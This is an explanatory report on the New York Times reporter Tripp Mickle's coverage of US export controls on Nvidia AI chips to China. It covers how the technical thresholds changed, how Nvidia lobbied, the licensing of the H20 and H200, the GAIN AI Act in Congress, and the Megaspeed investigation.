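# Tripp Mickle's New York Times reporting on AI chip export controls and China

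## The reporter, the chips and the rules

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and since 2022 the US government has limited which ones Nvidia may sell to China. Tripp Mickle, a technology reporter at The New York Times, has covered those limits, Nvidia's campaign against them, and the American industry's reliance on chips made in Taiwan. He is a reporter, not a columnist, so the policy opinions in his articles are those of the people he quotes.

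Mickle started out as a sportswriter and covered the business of the Olympics for SportsBusiness Journal. He then wrote about Apple, Google, bourbon and beer for eight years at The Wall Street Journal before joining the Times in 2022. His book *After Steve* follows Apple after the death of its founder, Steve Jobs. *Mickle to take on Google/Alphabet beat at NY Times* (Roush, 2025) describes it as the story of a power struggle between Tim Cook and the designer Jony Ive. Apple was his main subject at the Times too. By July 2024 he described his beat as "Apple and now, Nvidia" in an interview excerpted in *How NYT's Mickle approaches the Apple beat* (Roush, 2024). In April 2025 he took on Google as well, and continued to cover Apple until the paper found a successor.

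He came to export policy, then, by way of the companies it affects. The author page of Mickle at the Times shows that he wrote most of the early policy stories with colleagues, often Ana Swanson. His main articles on chips and China are these:

| Date | Byline | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Mickle, David McCabe, Ana Swanson | Lobbying by Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm ahead of tighter chip rules |
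| December 2024 | Meaghan Tobin, John Liu, Swanson, Mickle | A Chinese regulatory move against Nvidia, a week after new American curbs |
| Winter 2024–25 | Mickle, Paul Mozur | Nvidia's foreign sales, and the Biden administration rules that could slow them |
| January 2025 | Swanson, Mickle | The technology industry's fight against those rules |
| July 17, 2025 | Mickle | How Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, won permission to sell AI chips to China |
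| September 9, 2025 | Mickle, Cade Metz | Nvidia's response as Congress weighed limits on sales to China |
| February 2026 | Mickle | The industry's dependence on Taiwan |

In May 2025 the Times also reported that White House and congressional officials were scrutinising Apple's plan to put AI from the Chinese company Alibaba on iPhones in China (article excerpted in GigaLaw's *U.S. Scrutinizing Apple's Plans with Alibaba for AI Tools on iPhone*). Three people familiar with the deliberations said the officials worried that the deal would help Alibaba improve its AI, spread chatbots subject to Chinese censorship, and expose Apple further to Beijing's laws on censorship and data sharing.

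### From design to server

Nvidia designs its chips and hires a contract manufacturer to make them. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* names two firms able to manufacture such designs, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung. TSMC makes Nvidia's, which is why Taiwan matters so much to the industry. Packaging, the final stage of manufacture, joins the processor to memory and other chips to make a working product. Server makers then mount the finished chips in machines for data centres. Nvidia also sells its own complete systems under the name DGX.

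Training a large model takes thousands or even tens of thousands of chips, according to Fortune (2025). Each chip does a share of the arithmetic and passes its results to others, so the group's speed depends on how fast each chip calculates and how fast the chips exchange data. The first American rules set a threshold for each.

### Who grants permission

An export licence is government permission to export controlled goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau keeps a list of controlled goods, defined by technical thresholds, and a separate "Entity List" of foreign organisations that need a licence for goods other buyers can buy without one. It generally applies a "presumption of denial" to advanced chips bound for China. This is close to a ban, but *U.S. Export Controls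 and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes that the bureau can still approve individual cases.

Under the foreign direct product rules, the licence requirement extends to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The bureau can therefore require a licence for a chip made in Taiwan.

The bureau can also act without publishing a rule. *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, explains that the bureau may notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that some of its exports now need a licence because of the risk of military use. The bureau rarely sends these letters, but the controls on Nvidia's AI chips began with one.

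### The first limits and the A800

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export two chips to China or Russia, the A100, then its leading AI chip, and the H100, which was about to replace it. Nvidia made this public in a securities filing, quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The requirement could affect about $400 million in sales to China that Nvidia had expected that quarter. It also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 on both peak performance and chip-to-chip data transfer, as Converge Digest reported. The need to match on both became important because a future chip that fell short on either measure was not covered.

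A general rule followed on October 7. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified it by China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. The rule required a licence for a chip that met two conditions together:

- a total data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more, to and from other chips (not counting ordinary working memory);
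- a processing score of 4,800 or more.

The score is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by length stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting the chip's slower speed on longer numbers.

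Nvidia responded with the A800. Reuters reported in a November 2022 story carried by The Express Tribune that a Chinese distributor's specifications gave the chip's transfer rate as 400 gigabytes per second, a third less than the A100's 600. The other main specifications stayed the same or nearly so, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. Under the October test, the A100 needed a licence because its transfer rate reached 600 and it scored at least 4,800. The A800's lower transfer rate put it outside the control regardless of its computing speed, which was almost unchanged.

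Nvidia did this openly. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. The company did the same to the H100 in March 2023 and called the result the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives the H800's link speed as 400 gigabytes per second, down from the H100's 900.

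That paper is also the best evidence of how the slower link affected a Chinese user. DeepSeek's engineers were a capable team and got around the restriction, but it took real engineering effort. During training they avoided tensor parallelism, which splits a single step of the calculation across several chips and so needs constant traffic between them. They relied more on pipeline parallelism, which gives successive parts of the model to different chips, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. Each server also got eight fast network cards to make up for the weaker internal links.

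### Why the 2023 rule dropped the speed limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security came to much the same view. In October 2023, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the earlier control offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The new rule removed the data transfer condition. A data-centre chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more now fell under the strictest tier of control, whatever its data transfer speed. This included the A800 because it had essentially the same processing power as the A100.

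| | Link speed | Processing score | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 4,800 or more | Licence required | Licence required |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | Nearly unchanged | No licence under the chip test | Licence required |

A limit on the score alone would have left another loophole. A designer could divide a chip that scores 6,000 into three smaller chips that score 2,000 each. Each would be below 4,800, and a buyer could get the original computing power by ordering three times as many. The bureau therefore added a measure called performance density, which is the processing score divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic circuits. If the original chip had 800 square millimetres of such circuits, its density was 6,000 ÷ 800 = 7.5. Each smaller chip has a third of the score and a third of the area, so its density is also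 7.5. The 2023 rule put any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 in the strictest tier, so the three smaller chips would fall in that tier too.

The bureau set a second, lower tier for somewhat weaker data-centre chips. Exporters could notify the bureau of a planned sale of these chips to China and wait 25 days to learn whether it could go ahead without a licence. The rule also extended licensing to dozens of other countries, and to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operated. This was meant to limit diversion, the movement of controlled chips to buyers or places the rules do not allow.

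*All In* (2023), an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, interpreted the message to chip designers as "don't even bother" making high-performance chips for China, because the rules would catch up. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, was blunter. If a company redesigned a chip around a particular threshold in a way that enabled China to do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day", as quoted in *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules from the think tank CSIS. In practice, the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, according to *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours controls. The next chip stayed on the market much longer.

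### The H20

Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023, within weeks of the new rule. Because link speed was no longer part of the test, the company had to reduce the chip's processing power. The Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as a modified H100 with fewer processing cores. Having fewer cores lowers the chip's performance score and, if the silicon stays the same size, reduces its performance density in proportion.

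The 2023 thresholds allowed for a chip like that. A data-centre chip with a score between 1,600 and 2,400 needed neither a licence nor a notification under the chip test if its density was below 3.2. For example, a hypothetical chip that scores 2,300 and measures 800 square millimetres has a density of about 2.9, so it passes.

Neither measure counted memory, and Nvidia did not cut back on it. The H20 has high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. This matters most for inference, the running of a model after its training, when the processor may spend much of its time waiting for data. CSIS lists the omission of memory among the main technical gaps in the 2023 controls. The H20 was therefore rather good for a large share of AI companies' work, even though it was weak by the government's measures. In December 2024 the bureau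 restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but the H20 stayed on sale there until the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement in April 2025.

### A worldwide rule, briefly

By then the Biden administration had issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through third countries. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partner countries could have chips without a licence. Most other countries could buy them under a licensing system, with a cap on the total computing power each company could install in each country. Licence applications for China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial.

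Earlier rules had cost Nvidia sales in China, but this one affected customers nearly everywhere, and the company publicly attacked it. Mickle covered the dispute that winter in articles with Mozur and Swanson. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The controls aimed directly at China stayed in force.

### What the sources can support

The government published the thresholds above, and Nvidia's filing gives the date of the first restriction, so readers can check both. Motives and private meetings are harder to verify. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), for instance, relies on an unnamed former official for the timing of the August 2022 decision. The official recalled that China's military exercises around Taiwan that month, after a visit by House speaker Nancy Pelosi, made steps already "well under way" more urgent. The account is plausible,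 and the official may well have been present, but it is a recollection from about three years later that readers can't check.

Much reporting on chip policy relies on unnamed sources. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, from October 2025, described a Commerce Department inquiry into Megaspeed, a company suspected of helping Chinese firms get around the export rules. Its account was based on more than six such sources, who were either current or former officials or people who knew the companies involved. The paper also had a statement from the Singapore police, who said they were investigating Megaspeed for breaches of local law. The statement confirms the Singapore investigation, but it does not confirm the American inquiry or show that any chips went where they should not have.

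More sources make a claim more credible, but they add less if they all heard the same thing at the same meeting. Who the sources are also matters, because officials, lobbyists and company staff all have reasons to talk. For each disputed claim in the cases below, this report therefore gives the number of sources, where the Times disclosed it, and any document or named official that confirmed the claim.

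## How Nvidia won permission to sell to China

In early April 2025, Jensen Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club, where a seat cost $1 million. The chip industry widely expected the administration to restrict the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. After the dinner the administration held off, NPR reported on April 9 (Feng and Allyn, 2025, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*). Days later, the government began to require a licence for the H20 and apparently did not intend to grant any, so sales to China stopped. Nvidia expected the ban to cost it $5.5 billion (Kurtenbach, 2025, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*). It booked a $4.5 billion charge for the quarter, not counting lost sales.

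Some later summaries get this order wrong. Business Standard (2025), drawing on the Times and CNBC, lists the Mar-a-Lago dinner among Huang's responses to the ban, but NPR described the dinner while H20 sales were still legal. The dinner won Huang a short delay at most.

### The July reversal

Tripp Mickle's July 17 article, whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, describes what Huang did after the ban. He travelled with Trump, testified before Congress, charmed reporters in Washington and looked for allies in the White House. His most useful ally was David Sacks, a longtime Silicon Valley investor who had become Trump's AI adviser and also wanted to loosen the limits the Biden administration had left.

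A large chip deal with the United Arab Emirates preceded the final push on China, according to AI Exec's *How Nvidia beat the AI chip ban*, a newsletter summary of Mickle's article. Huang and Sacks could point to the deal as an example of their approach, in which America sells its chips widely and other countries build on American technology. But the UAE is an American partner, and the reasons for supplying it do not obviously apply to China, a rival.

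About a week before the article appeared, Huang met Trump in the Oval Office for nearly an hour, with Sacks there in support. Huang wanted the whole world to build on American chips, and he told Trump that leaving the huge Chinese market to local competitors was a serious mistake. Mickle reported that by the end of the meeting, Trump had said Nvidia could sell its chips in China again.

Mickle's sources for this were two anonymous people familiar with the meeting. Nvidia confirmed in an announcement that Huang met Trump that month and that H20 sales would resume, but described the meeting as a discussion of jobs, American manufacturing and leadership in AI. The meeting and the reversal are well established, but the claim that the meeting caused the reversal depends on the two anonymous sources and the timing.

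Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a different explanation on CNBC, linking the approval to trade talks in which China had agreed to supply rare earth magnets to American companies. *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the White House gave the same reason, at least in part. Lutnick was speaking on the record, and his department issues the licences, but he had an interest in presenting a concession as a trade. Both accounts may be true. Huang could have convinced Trump that the sales were harmless, and the talks could have given Trump something in return. The word "persuaded" in the Times headline gives Huang slightly more credit than this evidence supports.

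### Huang's case for selling

Huang argued that a ban sends Chinese buyers to Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, and that companies that buy American chips stay tied to American technology. He also said the chips on sale are too weak to give China much of an advantage.

The claim about Huawei is partly about money. Chinese AI companies need computing power and will buy it somewhere. If they buy from Chinese chipmakers, the chipmakers can spend the revenue on better chips and eventually compete with Nvidia in other countries. *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China* reports that China accounted for 13% of Nvidia's 2024 revenue and 24% of the revenue of AMD, its smaller American rival. Nvidia was still making this argument in the autumn, when Fortune summarised it as a warning that restrictions would only push Chinese developers towards domestic alternatives.

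The case for the controls is that selling a chip gives a Chinese developer computing power immediately, while any boost to Huawei from withholding chips would come later and is less certain. The Bureau of Industry and Security had justified its rules by the military uses of that computing power, and Beijing had its own reasons to build up Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington did. In July 2025, nearly three years after the first controls, Quartz reported that the vast majority of China's most advanced AI data centres still relied on Nvidia chips, often stockpiled through intermediaries or under old contracts. So the controls had not yet driven the leading users to Huawei, though Huang could fairly answer that he wanted to preserve this reliance on Nvidia.

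On the second claim, Huang liked to compare American technology to the dollar. In a podcast with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, he said it should be the world's standard in the same way. The comparison has a practical basis, because developers write programs for Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, and a company that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt and retest much of that code. Lutnick put it more crudely on CNBC, saying the idea was to sell Chinese businesses enough that "they get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them.

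A security official could reply that Chinese buyers will depend on Nvidia only while the Chinese alternatives are worse. That dependence would also be hard to use as leverage, because cutting off supply would send those customers to Huawei, the outcome Huang warned about. And a buyer who hears the commerce secretary talk about addiction has a good reason to look for another supplier.

Huang told Trump that the H20 was inferior to Nvidia's best processors, and Lutnick called it the company's fourth-best. That was a fair description for training large models, but less so for running them, where memory matters more. *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China* notes that the H20 had more memory than the H100 and faster access to it, which led some analysts to question whether Nvidia had weakened the chip for many purposes.

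The last two claims are also hard to reconcile, because a chip good enough to keep customers for long is probably good enough to matter. Huang needed the H20 to keep customers while being too weak to matter, and it is not clear that any chip can do both for more than a year or two as Chinese designs improve.

### The government's share

In August 2025 Trump made the sales conditional on Nvidia and AMD giving the US government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sold to China. Trump said he had negotiated this with Huang personally, as Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post, and he did not rule out similar deals for scaled-down versions of more advanced chips.

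The arrangement had two legal problems. The US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and a percentage of export revenue looks like a tax on exports. The Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the licences, also forbids the government to charge a fee for considering an application. The government could refuse the licences if the companies did not agree to pay, which weakens the obvious defence that they consented. But somebody would have to sue, and the two companies with the clearest grounds to do so had accepted the deal.

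The payment also confused the purpose of the controls. Fortune wrote that it turned them into "something like a bargaining chip". Taking 15% of the revenue did not reduce any danger the H20 posed to national security, and if the chip was harmless, the government had little reason to require a licence. The risk may have been small enough to accept in return for the money, but the rules contain no method for making that trade. AP News' *How Nvidia's chips became central to the U.S.-China trade war* (2025) noted the same month that officials' reasons for the controls had sometimes changed.

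### The H200

By December 2025 Huang was no longer arguing for weak chips. He said China would not accept degraded ones and that the controls had not slowed its progress, according to Brown's Associated Press report *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (2025). Some lawmakers still saw the sales as a security risk. Huang discussed export controls with Trump on December 3. He then told reporters he did not know whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the H200, a much stronger chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025).

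Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*). The government's share rose to 25%, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

This went well beyond the July decision. The H200 is from the same Hopper generation as the H100, which Washington had kept from China since 2022, and Nvidia had not weakened the H200 for the Chinese market. Supporters of the sale could still say that Blackwell was better, but they could no longer call the chip being sold too weak for serious training.

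Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export licensing as head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The article does not establish that any particular licence was wrongly granted.

The obstacle turned out to be in Beijing. Huang joined Trump's trip there at the last minute in May 2026, when Nvidia had not sold any H200s in China, Semafor reported. Trump said afterwards that the chips had come up and that "something could happen". Huang told reporters, "My sense is that over time the market will open," according to the Miami Herald.

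China's market opened slightly in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries under import permits that Beijing issued case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Most of the chips that the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* explained that in practice this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips.

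On November 17, Nvidia stopped pursuing these sales for the time being. Colette Kress, the finance chief standing in for Huang as chief executive, said the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China, Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported. The company's forecast for the next quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

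### Licences and deliveries

Two days after Kress spoke, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records that seemed to show a thriving trade. In *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the committee announced that the bureau had approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China. A Reuters story, which Deccan Chronicle published as *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), gives the period and the numbers for individual companies.

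The committee counted approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips together, but the reports on deliveries cover only the H200. They include Kessler's July testimony to Congress, described by Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, and a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the matter, which AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

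| Figure | What it counts | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD chips that companies asked to send to China | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| 879,868 | Nvidia and AMD chips that the bureau approved | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| 272,000 | The part of those approvals for Tencent (150,000), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000) | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| None | H200s sold in China | Mid-May 2026 |
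| "Very small quantity" | H200s that had reached mainland China or Hong Kong | Mid-July 2026 |
| About 600,000 | H200s in storage in Hong Kong | Early November 2026 |

The bureau thus approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to send. An EconoTimes article on the committee's records (2026) reports that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", so the figure of 879,868 counts approved chips, not sales. The label is also consistent with the report that Nvidia had sold nothing by mid-May. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) likewise reported more licensed buyers but hardly any deliveries.

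The Hong Kong stockpile is harder to reconcile with the rest. If Kessler was right in July and Reuters in November, nearly all of those 600,000 chips arrived within about four months. That is possible because the bureau had already issued many of the licences. Subtracting the 600,000 from the 879,868 wouldn't show how many chips remain to be shipped, because the larger number includes AMD chips and stops in May.

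The committee pointed out that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together, the four account for 272,000 of the 879,868 approved chips, or about 31%. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) noted that the Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after the bureau had cleared their licences. A place on the Pentagon list, which is separate from the Commerce Department's Entity List, does not by itself block a sale.

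### Who received the licences

On November 7, before the committee released its records, the Times reported on the lesser-known approved companies. One was New Matrix, a 17-month-old firm that the Commerce Department had cleared to assemble H200s into servers. Its listed address in Beijing was "a hollow gray shell with wires dangling from the ceiling", according to the article as summarised in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had no record of it.

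The Times then found two of New Matrix's main owners in the Chinese corporate records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the Commerce Department put on its Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the paper that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. In September the Times had found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List.

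The empty offices were observed directly and the ownership links come from documents, so another reporter could check both. The idea that New Matrix is a front is the analysts' inference. None of these findings shows that a chip went to a military user, and with so few H200s in the mainland, there may have been little to divert. But the reporting does call into question how well the bureau checked its applicants. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, said she doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing the necessary checks, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

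The bureau replied that it carefully reviews every application for security risks. It also said it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Both figures concern enforcement after violations, not the checks before approval that the Times was asking about. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology".

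The Times report and the committee's records give different figures for BYD. People familiar with the approvals told the paper that about two dozen companies had clearance, and that BYD was among those approved for tens of thousands of chips. The committee's figure is 4,000. The bureau may have approved more after May, when the committee's data end, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

### How Huang's argument held up

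Chinese companies turned to Chinese chips, as Huang had predicted. James wrote in August 2026 that domestic products were taking over the market and that the H200 had arrived too late. In December, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

The timing is awkward for Huang, however, because Washington had by then allowed H200 sales for a year. Beijing kept most of the chips out despite demand from Chinese technology companies, so the shift did not need an American ban to continue. Huang's defenders can say that Beijing learned from the earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers, and that permission in 2022 would have had a different effect from permission in 2025. That is plausible, but nobody can test it. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that bans encourage Chinese chipmaking than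 the claim that lifting them will stop it.

DeepSeek's statement is also relevant to whether Nvidia's customers stay tied to its technology. DeepSeek has evidently moved a good part of its live traffic, the work of running a finished model for users, to Huawei. Training is usually harder to move, and the statement doesn't show that DeepSeek has done so. The continuing demand for H200s suggests that many Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia when they have a choice. Huang seems to have been right about what the developers wanted but to have given too little weight to a government that could overrule them.

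No one properly tested the claim that the chips were too weak to matter. The H20 was only briefly part of the argument again before Huang himself dismissed degraded chips, and the H200 was never weak in that sense. Nvidia's position didn't depend on either chip. In November 2026, the same week it stopped shipping to China, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier.

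## The fight in Congress over China's access to computing power

In September 2025, as the Trump administration loosened limits on AI chip sales to China, Congress considered its own limits. On September 9, Tripp Mickle and Cade Metz reported in The New York Times (2025) that both chambers were weighing rules to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American companies before Chinese ones. Nvidia, which could have made as much as $50 billion from AI chips in China over the following year, responded with an unusual lobbying campaign. According to a summary of the article by TipRanks, a market news site, the company presented the rules, which Republicans had proposed, as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers".

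### The GAIN AI Act

The Senate's version was the GAIN AI Act, short for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, proposed it as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed that defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach measures to it that might fail on their own.

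The amendment would have given American customers a right of first refusal. If Tencent had ordered 10,000 H20s, Nvidia would have had to offer them to American buyers first, and could have sought permission to export only the ones they turned down. The same would have applied to sales to other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

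Banks called this an "America First amendment" and said on Steve Bannon's podcast that nothing was more America First than "making sure that our chips don't go to our enemies". But a right of first refusal only lets Americans buy first. Once they have all the chips they want, the rest can still go to China unless those sales are banned.

"Doomers" is a Silicon Valley name for people who worry that AI could destroy humanity. Their opponents, the accelerationists, want to speed up AI for its economic value. Mickle and Metz traced the label "doomers" to effective altruism, a movement that began almost two decades ago and judges good works by how many people they help. Some of its members decided they could help the most people by protecting humanity from AI.

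The label fit Banks poorly. He talked about China and American buyers, and he did so on Bannon's show, where left-wing paranoia would be unlikely. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe do support chip controls, as Nvidia could fairly have said, but that has little bearing on whether American companies should get chips first. Mickle and Metz wrote that the campaign had muddied the debate and shocked the bill's Republican supporters. "Muddied" is the reporters' own judgement of the campaign, not of the bill.

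Nvidia made a better, factual objection that it never deprived American customers in order to serve the rest of the world, so the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, developed this case in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*. He cited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Howell also called it protectionist for the bill to cover older chips designed to comply with the existing rules. He expected the paperwork to slow deliveries to American and foreign customers, and the loss of foreign revenue to hold back innovation.

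Some of these objections conflict with each other. If American buyers already had enough chips, they would decline the offer, and Nvidia would lose little beyond the time it spent asking. Nvidia would lose a lot of Chinese business only if Americans wanted the chips, in which case the shortage would be real. The delay could still matter. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, warned that Huawei would fill orders while American companies were still doing paperwork.

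The Senate passed its defence bill with the amendment on October 9, 2025, but the House bill had no equivalent, and negotiators had left the measure out by December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing. That backing probably mattered more than any talk of doomers. Trump approved H200 sales to China on December 8.

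### Why control computing power at all

The people Nvidia called doomers have an argument for controlling chips that predates the bill. Its best-known statement is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute, which means computing power. Data and algorithms are information, and it is very hard to take them back once someone has copied them. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make them easier to govern:

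- **Detectable:** training a leading model takes thousands of chips, in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity.
- **Excludable:** a supplier can refuse to hand chips over.
- **Quantifiable:** a regulator can count chips and knows roughly what each can do.
- **Concentrated in supply:** very few firms can make advanced chips, many of them in Taiwan, so a government needs the cooperation of only a handful of companies.

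A government could use this power to slow a rival country or to enforce safety rules on every developer, including its own. A regulator that knows where the chips are can see who can train a very large model, require tests, and cut off a company that refuses.

The aims of slowing China and enforcing AI safety rules can conflict. Export controls slow China if they leave it with less computing power. Safety enforcement depends on developers continuing to use chips that regulators can monitor and withhold. If a ban drives China to make its own chips, as Huang argued, American regulators will have no control over them. A strict ban might therefore slow China for some years but make a later safety agreement harder to enforce. The GAIN AI Act would have done little for either aim.

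Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that the approach has limits. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Some dangerous models may be too small to reach the threshold. Careless controls could also invade privacy or concentrate power in a few hands.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the argument to China in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had just alarmed investors with a cheap and capable model, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that the cost of a given ability had been falling for years and companies used the savings to build better models. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and thought it might happen in 2026 or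 2027. He argued that if China could get millions of chips, it would have such systems too, and might put more of its effort into military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would lead for a time, and might extend that lead by using AI to build better AI.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and other Chinese labs. It also needs many chips itself, so it benefits when Chinese buyers can't bid for them. That is a reason to check Amodei's argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. According to his essay, DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including models that were legal to sell to China at the time, while Amodei was worried about millions. Smuggling a few thousand chips wouldn't weaken his case, but smuggling hundreds of thousands would start to.

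### Megaspeed

Chip export controls work only if someone knows where the chips go. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, has been the hardest public test of that. Ana Swanson, Mickle and Paul Mozur investigated it for The New York Times in October 2025. In an interview excerpted in *How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story* (Roush, 2026), Mickle said he first heard about the company in early August 2025.

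Megaspeed split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023. Trade records list more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, to its Malaysian subsidiary between June 2024 and June 2025. Most of the chips came from the American subsidiary of Inspur, the Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Legal experts told The Times that this American subsidiary could buy freely from Nvidia. Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China over the internet, which was not necessarily illegal.

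The evidence of smuggling was weaker. An American official inspected a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in September 2024, and three people familiar with the visit said that Nvidia equipment still in boxes had raised concern. They said officials suspected that some chips had gone on to China but had no conclusive evidence. Nvidia said that its staff had visited several times and found no diversion, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Megaspeed said it complied with all applicable laws. The Commerce Department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

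Thirteen months later, the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the inquiry in a joint statement, which said that Commerce had begun examining Megaspeed in 2024 and that Justice was now leading a criminal investigation (EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales*, 2026). Officials had also checked the company in person in Singapore in June 2025 (CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). US authorities said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). The Times was right about the inquiry, but whether Megaspeed broke the law remains unknown. No charges or court filings were public as of December 1, 2026 (Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice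 Department*, 2026).

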